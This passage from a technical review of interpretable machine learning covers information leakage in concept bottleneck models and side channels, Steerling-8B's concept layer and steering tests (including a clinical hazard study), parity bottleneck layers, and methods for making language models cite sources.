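| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The second soft model named 82.1% of the birds correctly but almost never got all of a bird's attributes right. Corrections soon made the jointly trained soft models worse but improved the hard models. Predicting concepts in sequence is slower, taking 173 seconds instead of 27 for one pass through the hospital data. Makonnen and colleagues note that the later stochastic concept bottleneck learns how concepts vary together partly to avoid this slow sequence.

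The bird results look better than they are because the majority-vote attributes identify the species. The last model's two percentages are nearly equal, as we would expect if it had only become better at recognising species and listing their usual attributes.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that hard concepts can also leak when they are irrelevant to the task, by carrying unintended information to the predictor. For example, a selector might wrongly answer "yes" more often for one class than another, and a predictor trained on the selector's output could learn this pattern. Training the predictor on true concepts, as Havasi and colleagues do, prevents it from learning the selector's errors.

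### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalise any information in them beyond the concept. For a yes/no concept, the target score is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Training adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the score and its target, weighted by γ. It also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

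Suppose the selector gives the two species in the feathers example scores of 2.5 and 3.5. A predictor that splits the scores at 3 would always be right without the noise, but right only 69% of the time with it. The penalty also pulls both scores towards 3, where the difference between them disappears. The aim is to bring I(Z; X | C) to zero for each score Z and its concept C, so that someone who already knows the true concept learns nothing more about the image from the score.

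To test this, the researchers left some known factors off the list of concepts. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these factors the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table compares ordinary bottlenecks with models trained under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty |
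|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the artificial scenes, the penalty removed all the leakage, and accuracy collapsed because the remaining concepts contain almost no information about the shape the model had to name. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for highly varied images.

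A low figure in this test doesn't prove that a model has no leaks. With a weak penalty, the hidden information in the artificial scenes was only 2.5%, yet the model named every shape correctly. The test measured floor and wall colours, but the scores evidently still carried the shape.

Some of the benefit involved no trade-off, because ordinary bottleneck scores also revealed the orientation of the scenes, which neither the concepts nor the answer required. Even the weak penalty removed this information. Weak and moderate penalties also gave the best results when an expert corrected some of the concepts, except on the animals, where all the methods did about equally well.

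Kalampalikis and colleagues limit leakage by cutting connections. In their design, CREAM, a builder specifies which concepts may affect which classes, so the score for "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". On the clothing pictures, a version without this restriction reached 90.3%, well above the 60% ceiling, while a version with it reached 57.3%. A restricted model could still encode extra information in its concept scores, for example by using lower scores for "tops" to mean shirts and higher ones to mean pullovers, but the trained model showed no sign of doing so. The method also requires knowing which concepts matter for each class.

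### A side channel with a switch

A builder who can't accept the ceiling can let the missing information through openly. Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes/no units alongside the hard concepts, 100 for the bird dataset and 20 for the patient dataset. The predictor receives both, and training lets the unnamed units carry any information that helps predict the answer.

The user can switch this side channel off. A small extra network then estimates the values of the unnamed units from the concepts alone, so nothing else about the photograph reaches the predictor. Among models trained on only some of the concepts, those using the side channel were about as accurate as a leaky soft model. With the channel off, they were about as accurate as a hard model that never had one. Corrections remained effective, though somewhat less so for birds when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

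The same setup gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

If the concepts provide 2 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts and image together provide 4, completeness is 0.5. If completeness is low, the builder should look for missing concepts before relying on the side channel.

### How much the side channel decides

Completeness measures the information the concepts could give the predictor, which may differ from the information the predictor uses. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a linear predictor that gives every concept a weight of zero and takes the answer from one unnamed unit. If that unit contains only information that the concepts also contain, completeness is 1, even though a reader can't see how any concept led to the answer.

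Their *Sidechannel Independence Score*, or SIS, measures use directly:

1. Run the model normally on a set of test inputs and record its answers.
2. Replace the side channel with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average value over the training data, and run the model again.
3. Count how often the two answers agree.

If 600 of 1,000 answers agree, SIS is 60%. (The formula that Debot and Marra use gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points for this case, although their own example says 2.)

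They also use the comparison in training, penalizing the difference between the two sets of output probabilities. They consider this a stronger aim than that of earlier methods, which encouraged the predictor to use the concepts as much as possible. For example, a bird classifier might combine every listed attribute with an unnamed cue. It would make full use of its concepts, since correcting any attribute would change the answer, but changing the cue would change the answer too. Removing reliance on the side channel leaves the concepts as the only source of information about the bird, so a model that is still accurate must be using them.

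In the experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts were enough to do the task. For example, one task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the identities of the digits, which fully determine the sum. With the penalty, models with a neural network as predictor could stop using the side channel and remain accurate. Models with a linear predictor couldn't, because a linear predictor is too simple to work out the sum from the concepts.

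On photographs of faces, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. For judging whether someone was young, it moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Two methods that encourage concept use raised SIS less than the penalty did.

SIS can be misleadingly high when one answer is very common. If the full model answers "no" 90% of the time and the version without a side channel always answers "no", SIS is 90%, even though every "yes" came from the side channel. The replacement value may also be unlike anything the predictor saw in training, in which case some answers will change for that reason alone.

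CREAM can include a side channel too, and Kalampalikis and colleagues measure its influence by dividing the credit for the model's performance. Let v be the reduction in the predictor's loss when it receives the concepts C, the side channel Z or both. The credit for the concepts is

φ_C = ½ v(C) + ½ [v(C, Z) − v(Z)],

which averages what the concepts add on their own and what they add to the side channel. The side channel's credit, φ_Z, works the same way. The importance ratio is φ_C / (φ_C + φ_Z). If v is 0.6 for the concepts, 0.3 for the side channel and 1.0 for both, the credits are 0.65 and 0.35, and the ratio is 0.65.

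The researchers ask for a ratio above 0.5, so that the concepts contribute more than the side channel. To raise it, they switch off the whole side channel at random during training, typically 80% of the time. On the bird data, accuracy hardly changed when they removed up to 55% of the concepts. When the side channel had been off 80% of the time in training, the ratio stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left, whereas at 10% it fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were gone.

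Kalampalikis and colleagues describe a model above the threshold as interpretable, but their results on clothing pictures show that the threshold is lenient. The full model reached 92.4% accuracy with a ratio of 0.80. If the concepts alone can't exceed 60%, removing the side channel must change the answer for at least 32% of the pictures, so SIS could be no higher than about 68%. Shuffling the side channel's values among the pictures cut accuracy by 35 points. For a T-shirt, the concepts only narrow the answer to "tops", and the side channel's unnamed numbers determine which kind of top it is. The ratio is an average over all pictures, so it can be high even when the concepts fail to explain a particular answer.

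### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but people care greatly about accuracy, and when the list of concepts is incomplete, an accurate predictor must receive information that the true concepts don't contain. He therefore focuses on where to put that information.

In the feathers example, the leaked information sits in the same number that an expert overwrites, so a true correction destroys it. Espinosa Zarlenga divides the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. He calls leakage *benign* under two conditions:

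- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together hold everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much about the answer as the true concept would.

These conditions describe the representation, but the predictor may still use it badly. A *hybrid* model has one unit per concept and a set of unnamed units, which separates concept information from other information by design. With the usual joint training, corrections can still have no effect on its predictions.

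His remedy is an extra loss:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

For each training image, the program computes the representation, replaces the concept parts with the true concepts, leaves the rest unchanged and measures the predictor's error. It adds this error, multiplied by a weight of 5 or 10 in the bird experiments, to the usual losses. The predictor is thus trained on fully corrected inputs that still contain the leaked information. In one model, this added only about 10% to the training time.

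Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency, provided that corrections affect only the concept parts and the predictor is flexible enough. He hypothesises that it also leads to localization, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, and reading a true concept from where the program has just written it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

He tested the idea on the birds with 22 of the 112 attributes. The strict model, with its predictor trained on true concepts, identified species with 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 unnamed units and the extra loss reached 73.3%. The two predicted the attributes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. Corrections improved the large hybrid only when it was trained with the extra loss. That version also stayed ahead of the strict model on average over the whole range of corrections.

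The pattern held on four other tasks, including one that used only 9 of 85 animal attributes. That task also shows why the residual matters. Some models there had no residual, so they could not store leaked information where corrections wouldn't affect it. With the extra loss, these models started out more accurate than the strict model but became less accurate than it as corrections began.

### Reasons that are not on the list

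These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they don't show that the listed concepts explain the model's answers. Debot and Marra had already warned that a model can respond well to corrections while getting much of its information through a side channel.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments supports this warning. He trained an ordinary network, with no bottleneck and no concept loss, using the extra loss and overwriting 22 of its units with true attributes. The network learned to respond to corrections. Before any correction, the units predicted their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81, which he takes as a sign that localization emerges by itself. But if an opaque network can learn to respond to corrections, such responses are poor evidence that a model's concepts account for its uncorrected answers.

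For each species, he also compared the five units weighted most heavily by the strict model's predictor with the five weighted most heavily by the hybrid's. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starts and 2.0 for a hybrid without the extra loss. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the concepts in a similar way to the strict model. The comparison is less informative about the 500 unnamed units, because many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If switching those units off left the hybrid no more accurate than the strict model, its answer would have to change for at least a quarter of the photographs.

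Espinosa Zarlenga replies that every incomplete list has this problem. He argues that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either, so he sees little reason to choose it over a more accurate model that offers the same partial explanation.

Suppose two birds match on all 22 attributes and differ only in leg colour, which isn't on the list. A strict model with hard concepts and no attribute errors must give both the same answer, so if they belong to different species, it gets at least one wrong. But the reader can see everything the predictor received. The hybrid may name both birds correctly, but since their lists are identical, nothing on the list can explain why its answers differ.

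The strict model's list doesn't fully describe the birds, but it records everything its predictor received. The reply confuses describing the birds with recording the predictor's input. It is right about the selector, because in both models an unreadable network produces the attributes, perhaps from the wrong part of the bird.

Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested while nobody agrees on a definition of interpretability. SIS partly answers this objection by measuring how often an answer depends on something other than the concepts. He sets aside the worry that leaked information lets a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, because all neural networks can do this. They can, but blocking such patterns is one reason to build a strict bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds, their concept models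 made fewer errors than the ordinary network.

The better design depends on what people want the explanation for. The hybrid with the extra loss is better for a radiologist who corrects what she can see on an X-ray and mainly wants the best final grade. Someone who has to show that nothing outside an agreed list reached the final decision step needs hard concepts and no side channel, and must accept the lower accuracy. A researcher who wants to learn from the predictor's weights whether tremors themselves predict Parkinson's disease needs the same design and must accept the same loss of accuracy.

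A side channel that can be switched off is a useful compromise, because the system can show its answers with and without the channel for each case. If "ankle boot" changes to "sandal" when the channel is off, the user knows that the concepts were only enough to identify the picture as a shoe.

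## Putting a concept layer inside a language model

A list of 112 attributes is long enough for identifying birds, but a language model may need to write about anything. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) began with tasks that needed only a short list of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (CB-LLMs), they used ChatGPT to propose concepts for classifying film reviews, Yelp reviews and news stories. The news concepts included world affairs, sport, business and technology.

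Madsen and colleagues consider such lists good but far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. To build the list, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged similar tags into concepts. Each concept has a name, a description and a set of characteristic words. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text with these concepts.

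People also rated how well different names fitted a concept's characteristic words, from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-made names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the words, but they are not evidence of what the concepts represent inside Steerling-8B, because the names and words existed before training began.

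### An exact split of every score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in, in any order. For each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output head, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

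Each of the 33,732 listed concepts has a direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1. The named part, k̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. The unnamed part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains: ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output head only multiplies and adds, so the score for a word y splits in the same way:

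score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y holds the output head's weights for that word. Suppose the three parts give the word "goal" 2.0, 5.0 and 0.5, for a total of 7.5, and the concept "football" supplies 1.2 of the named part. Setting its activation to zero and leaving everything else alone lowers the score to exactly 6.3.

This exactness guarantees less than it seems to. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because the program defines the residual as the remainder, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. They would add up just as exactly if the concept directions were random. The output head receives the same input as it would without the concept layer, so deleting the layer from the finished model would change its answers only if someone were editing the concepts.

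The unnamed concepts and the residual are both side channels, so the named concepts are not a bottleneck. Training does encourage the model to use its concepts by randomly dropping part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

An earlier version of the design, presented in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output head. This cut the direct path from the hidden state to the output, but the unnamed concepts still bypassed the named ones. The paper described interpretability as imposing a small fixed tax.

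When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%. They judged the loss too large and kept the residual.

### Four losses and substituted labels

Madsen and colleagues train the network and its concept layer together with four losses:

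1. The *language modelling loss* measures how badly the model predicts the masked words.
2. The *concept loss* compares the named activations with the labels. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the program first computes the probability that the concept is active at one or more of the passage's masked positions. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three positions give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
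3. The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed part to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correct named concepts. The better it does this, the smaller the residual.
4. The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The language modelling loss encourages the usual concept leakage. If the activation for "sports" can also help predict words that have nothing to do with sport, training rewards the model for using it that way.

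To limit this, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replace the model's named activations with the labels before the model predicts the words. They do this every time at the start of pretraining (the first stage, on 1.2 trillion tokens), then gradually reduce it to half the time. During mid-training, the next stage, on 150 billion tokens, the rate falls to zero because the finished model will have no labels.

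The substitution helps keep the concept directions tied to their names. In a test on small models, a separate language model rated how well the words each concept makes more likely matched the concept's name. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the substitution rate stopped at one half, but only about 2.6 when it fell to zero during pretraining. The models predicted text equally well.

However, this protects against leakage much less than independent training, in which the predictor learns only from true concepts. Here the labels are another model's predictions, which may be wrong, and they replace only the named part. The program also sometimes replaces the unnamed part with its ideal value, the hidden state minus the correct named part. When it replaces both at once, the two parts add up to the complete hidden state again.

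The independence loss detects only linear relationships. For example, if a quantity is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the quantity determines the square. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output head is linear. That suits the arithmetic of the split, but a low loss doesn't show that the two parts carry separate information.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

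Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation belong to the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. The difference between the predicted and actual changes in a score must stay within a chosen tolerance.
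- **Validity:** the interventions resemble situations that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** each variable's description accurately covers what the variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The conditions from nativeness to validity make up causal faithfulness, and the other two make up semantic faithfulness.

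The "goal" example meets the agreement condition with no error, because subtracting 1.2 from 7.5 correctly predicts 6.3. Subtraction works for an edit at the concept layer and for the scores at a single position. An edit earlier in the network also changes the later layers' calculations, so subtraction no longer predicts its effect. Even at the concept layer, the program has to hold the residual fixed, because a residual recalculated after the edit would cancel the change.

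Steerling-8B is a diffusion model so that it can validly measure how much an input word matters, which it does by comparing the word with a mask. The model saw many masked words in training, so a mask is a normal way to represent missing information. An ordinary image classifier isn't trained on blanked-out patches, so they can make its predictions unreliable.

Nativeness holds only in a weak sense. The named activations lie on the path to the output, but because of the residual, the unedited output would be the same without them.

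Madsen and colleagues state that leakage can violate the interpretation condition even when nativeness, agreement and validity all hold, as with the "sports" variable that also encodes gender.

The measures they track during training would not reveal this leakage. The concept loss measures whether the model detects the right concepts, but a correct score can still leak extra information, as the feathers example showed. The rating for matching names depends only on each concept's fixed direction, not on what makes the concept active. The independence loss compares the named part with the unnamed part, so it doesn't measure extra information within the named activations.

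### What counts as a concept

For coverage, Madsen and colleagues use a measure they call concept contribution:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a word's score, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. For "goal", this is (2.0 + 5.0) / 7.5, or 93%. But the named concepts supply only 2.0 of the 7.5, or 27%. A reader who sees "93% from concepts" could easily assume that the list of named concepts explains nearly all of the score.

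Ignoring the signs can also mislead. If the named part contributes 3.0, the unnamed part −3.0 and the residual 0.5, the concepts cancel out and the score of 0.5 equals the residual, yet concept contribution is still 92%.

The table shows how Steerling-8B scored after each stage of training. The last stage taught it to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
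|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between names and favoured words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, likewise put the concept layer's contribution at over 84%. All of these figures combine named and unnamed concepts. The scaling and training results do not include a figure for named concepts alone, although the program already computes everything needed for one.

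Concept contribution depends partly on the unnamed part. When Madsen and colleagues tested a compressed way of storing the unnamed concepts' directions, concept contribution fell from about 90% to 80%, but the match between the named concepts and their words didn't change. Removing the residual automatically raises concept contribution to 100% without making the named concepts explain any more.

People can study an unnamed concept after training and name it, but that is explanation after the fact, with the same doubts about whether the name covers everything the variable encodes. Until someone does this, only the named share shows how much of a score the list explains. A side-channel score like Debot and Marra's would also help, by measuring how often the model would choose the same word without the unnamed concepts and the residual.

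The other measures also need careful interpretation. The concept loss is tiny, but it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If each passage had ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 10/33,732, would have a loss of 0.0027 without recognising any of them.

The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning, meaning the named and unnamed parts overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary text, but they haven't tested this explanation.

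### Does it scale, and what does it cost?

Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models of various sizes, with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power. They also found that all four measures in the table improved as the models used more computing power.

These smaller models reasonably support the idea that the performance loss from adding a concept layer doesn't grow with size. In the fitted curves, the concept models even improve faster than the ordinary ones. But Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest concept models, which start at a disadvantage because the list of concepts is so large for their size. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter network, but only about 4% of Steerling-8B.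 We therefore can't use the curves to estimate precisely how much loss remains at 8 billion parameters.

The researchers predicted Steerling-8B's language modelling loss from smaller concept models. The largest of these used about 31 times as much computation as the smallest, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest. The predicted loss was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The researchers didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer, which would have directly measured the layer's effect on performance.

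Their predictions for the interpretability measures were mixed. Using computation alone, they predicted that concept contribution would be 91.5% after mid-training, but it was 87.6%. They predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the actual loss was better, at 1.55. But it was much worse than a second prediction of 0.62, which took model size and amount of data into account separately. A rise in concept contribution doesn't show that larger models rely more on the named concepts, because the unnamed ones could account for the whole rise.

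Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, slightly ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind four other models of similar size (60.0% to 67.3%). After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, averaged 54.7%.

The competing models used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B, so its results are respectable for the amount it used. Those models were also trained on different data with different methods, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept layer hurts performance. All of these models are old or weak by current standards, and nobody has shown that the design works in a frontier model.

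### Steering towards a concept

A concept direction can also steer what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues add the direction to the hidden state at masked positions, in a chosen layer and every later one. They tested 72 concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low.

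| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. For roughly a third of less common concepts, activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. They think this was because training had not included such steering, which is a failure of the validity condition.

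They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training. These phases pushed the model towards a concept and rewarded it for activating that concept and favouring its characteristic words. Steering improved, but the combined score only matched that of a simple prompt on the earlier model.

Such practice makes the concepts more useful for controlling the model, but it makes steering weaker evidence about whether the explanations are faithful. A model can learn to respond when someone steers it towards "football" without relying on that concept the rest of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to respond to corrections of its internal units.

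### A test on clinical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 patient cases and asked whether each one contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a suicide risk. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages with identifying details removed.

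Without steering, the model detected 51 of the 144 hazards, or 35%. It also flagged 78 of the 256 harmless cases, or 30%, so it barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases.

The steering results cover the 132 hazards in the cases that the doctor wrote. The model had detected 47 of them and missed 85. For each case, the researchers used the other cases to choose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. They then fixed those concepts at a new value throughout the answer. They tried several values, including zero and a high value typical of detected hazards (the 95th percentile). For comparison, they set random concepts to zero or one.

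| Intervention | Misses corrected (of 85) | Detections lost (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between their main result (17 corrections and 25 losses) and the result for random concepts (p = 0.84). They conclude that changing hazard concepts disturbed the model's answers without correcting its reasoning.

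The last row of the table casts doubt on even this conclusion, because setting random concepts to zero changed the verdict in 55 of the 132 cases. It should have done almost nothing, since half of all activations were below 0.00001. According to Guide Labs, the released program also uses only the most active concepts, and a random concept will seldom be among them.

Ordinary random variation between answers could explain this, because the model's settings for the unsteered answers allowed random word choices. If the model had answered all the cases again, detecting 36% of hazards regardless of its earlier verdicts, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and lost about 64% of the detections. Steering with random concepts corrected 31% and lost 62%. Basu and colleagues don't report a second run without steering, which would have shown how much the answers vary without it.

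The low starting accuracy also makes the test harder to interpret, because Steerling-8B may lack the relevant medical knowledge, and concept editing can't supply it. The researchers did find such knowledge in Qwen 2.5 7B, where a probe distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, but they didn't report the same probe for Steerling-8B. Adding a learned direction to Qwen's hidden state corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 detections, so some steering can help with these cases.

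The test by Basu and colleagues is also weak evidence of how well Guide Labs' own steering method works. They used a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They published their results in March 2026, before Madsen and colleagues released their technical report in June, and don't say whether their version had received the steering practice. They also overrode activations directly at every position, whereas Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* recommends adding concept directions only at positions that are still masked.

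The list covers general subjects, from sport to computer code. Basu and colleagues describe it as 33,732 medical concepts from a curated medical atlas, but Atlas is the name of Guide Labs' labelling system. The list may lack the specific concepts needed to recognise, say, that a drug is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease.

The researchers also suggest that steering failed because concepts contribute very little to the model, given that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But most activations should be near zero, because any one text should involve only a few of the concepts on such a long list. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts per case, and Madsen and colleagues deliberately limit the named part to 32 concepts at a time after pretraining.

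In the study, the concepts chosen for steering had almost the same average activation in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051), so there was little reason to expect that changing them would affect whether the model detected a hazard.

The study is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to correct a model this way, because a named concept and an exact formula didn't produce a working correction on a realistic task. Repeating the test with fixed word choices, a newer version and the recommended steering method would show how much of the failure is due to the design.

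### Parity bottleneck layers

Steerling-8B has named concepts but lets information bypass them. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) instead block one route inside every layer of a language model, but they leave the features on that route unnamed.

Each layer has two main parts, attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block called the MLP, which then processes each position separately. Mack and colleagues replace the MLP's usual input with a few active features from a very large set. Since the MLP receives nothing else, it can't use any information these features leave out.

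The program calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number, because storing a separate direction for every feature in every layer would take too much memory. It writes the number in binary and, for each coordinate of the direction, counts the ones in a fixed subset of the digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate based on the first and last digits is positive, while one based on only the first digit is negative. The method is named after parity, the property of being even or odd.

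The researchers choose the subsets so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, the overlap between two directions is at most about 0.06, where 1 means they are identical.

The method makes each MLP's input a true bottleneck, but not the model as a whole. Attention still receives the full hidden state, so it can carry information that bypasses the features. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before attention, but the features became harder to interpret.

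Mack and colleagues compared their features with those of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained afterwards to break down an ordinary model's hidden states into features. On three tasks, including choosing the right pronoun, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer of their own features than sparse autoencoder features. The advantage was smallest on a task known to depend mainly on attention, as expected, because the bottleneck leaves attention unchanged.

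In a test, automatic descriptions fit the features less well than they fit the autoencoders' features. Making a feature part of the computation makes it more useful for changing the output, but doesn't make it easier to describe.

Training also takes much more computation. Mack and colleagues estimate that their models need 8 to 14 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the same loss an ordinary model reached with 3 billion, and each token took about 1.2 times as long to process.

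## Making a model cite and checking that its citations are correct

People can open and read a page that a language model cites, but they can't look up an unnamed feature inside the model. A citation is *correct* if the cited page supports the statement, even if the model answered from memory, as in the Berlin example.

Builders have four main ways of obtaining citations. The table shows what each one guarantees by design.

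| Method | Source exists | Quotation is exact | Source supports the claim | Source was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding sources after the answer | Yes | Only if a program copies it | No | No |
| Asking the model for markers | Only if a program checks them | No | No | No |
| Constraining the model to quote | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing evidence before writing | Yes, if a program matches it to the text | Yes, with the same check | No | Partly |

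None of these methods guarantees that a cited passage supports the claim. A program can check that the passage exists and that a quotation matches it exactly, but judging whether it supports the claim requires a human reader or another fallible model.

### Sources added afterwards and markers on request

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared the first two methods on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. In one test, ChatGPT answered without any documents, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. In the other, ChatGPT received five 100-word passages and was told to cite them by number. The two sets of answers contained similar shares of the expected facts (38% and 40%), but the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences when the program added the citations afterwards,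 compared with 73.6% when the model wrote them itself.

Even the correct citations among the 26.7% did not influence the answer, because ChatGPT had finished writing before the program chose any passage. With markers, the passages could have influenced the answer, but the design doesn't show that they did. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced the decision to write a marker in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to many components spread across the network. It did not map the components that produce the answer, so it doesn't show whether the two sets of components overlap.

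Commercial search engines adopted citation markers early. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had people check the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

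### Exact quotations

GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, writes an answer followed by a document title and a quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, constrained the quotation so that it could only reproduce text from the retrieved documents. The model generates its output in this order:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

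The quote doesn't appear in the first factor, so it can't affect how the model writes the answer. But it can affect which answer the user sees, because the system generates several answer-quote pairs and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Menick and colleagues say they don't try to guarantee that the quote explains why the model gave its answer.

People judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least confident about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. The researchers warn that an exact quotation can support a false claim, because the source may be wrong or the model may pick a misleading passage.

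### Strict quotation or later repair

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested whether it is better to force exact quotations or to correct them afterwards. Their system, FullCite, requires a citation after every claim. Each citation gives a document's identifier and a quotation of 20 to 512 characters, for example:

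`{doc_id: 2, snippet: The library is closed on Mondays.}`

They tried three ways of obtaining this format:

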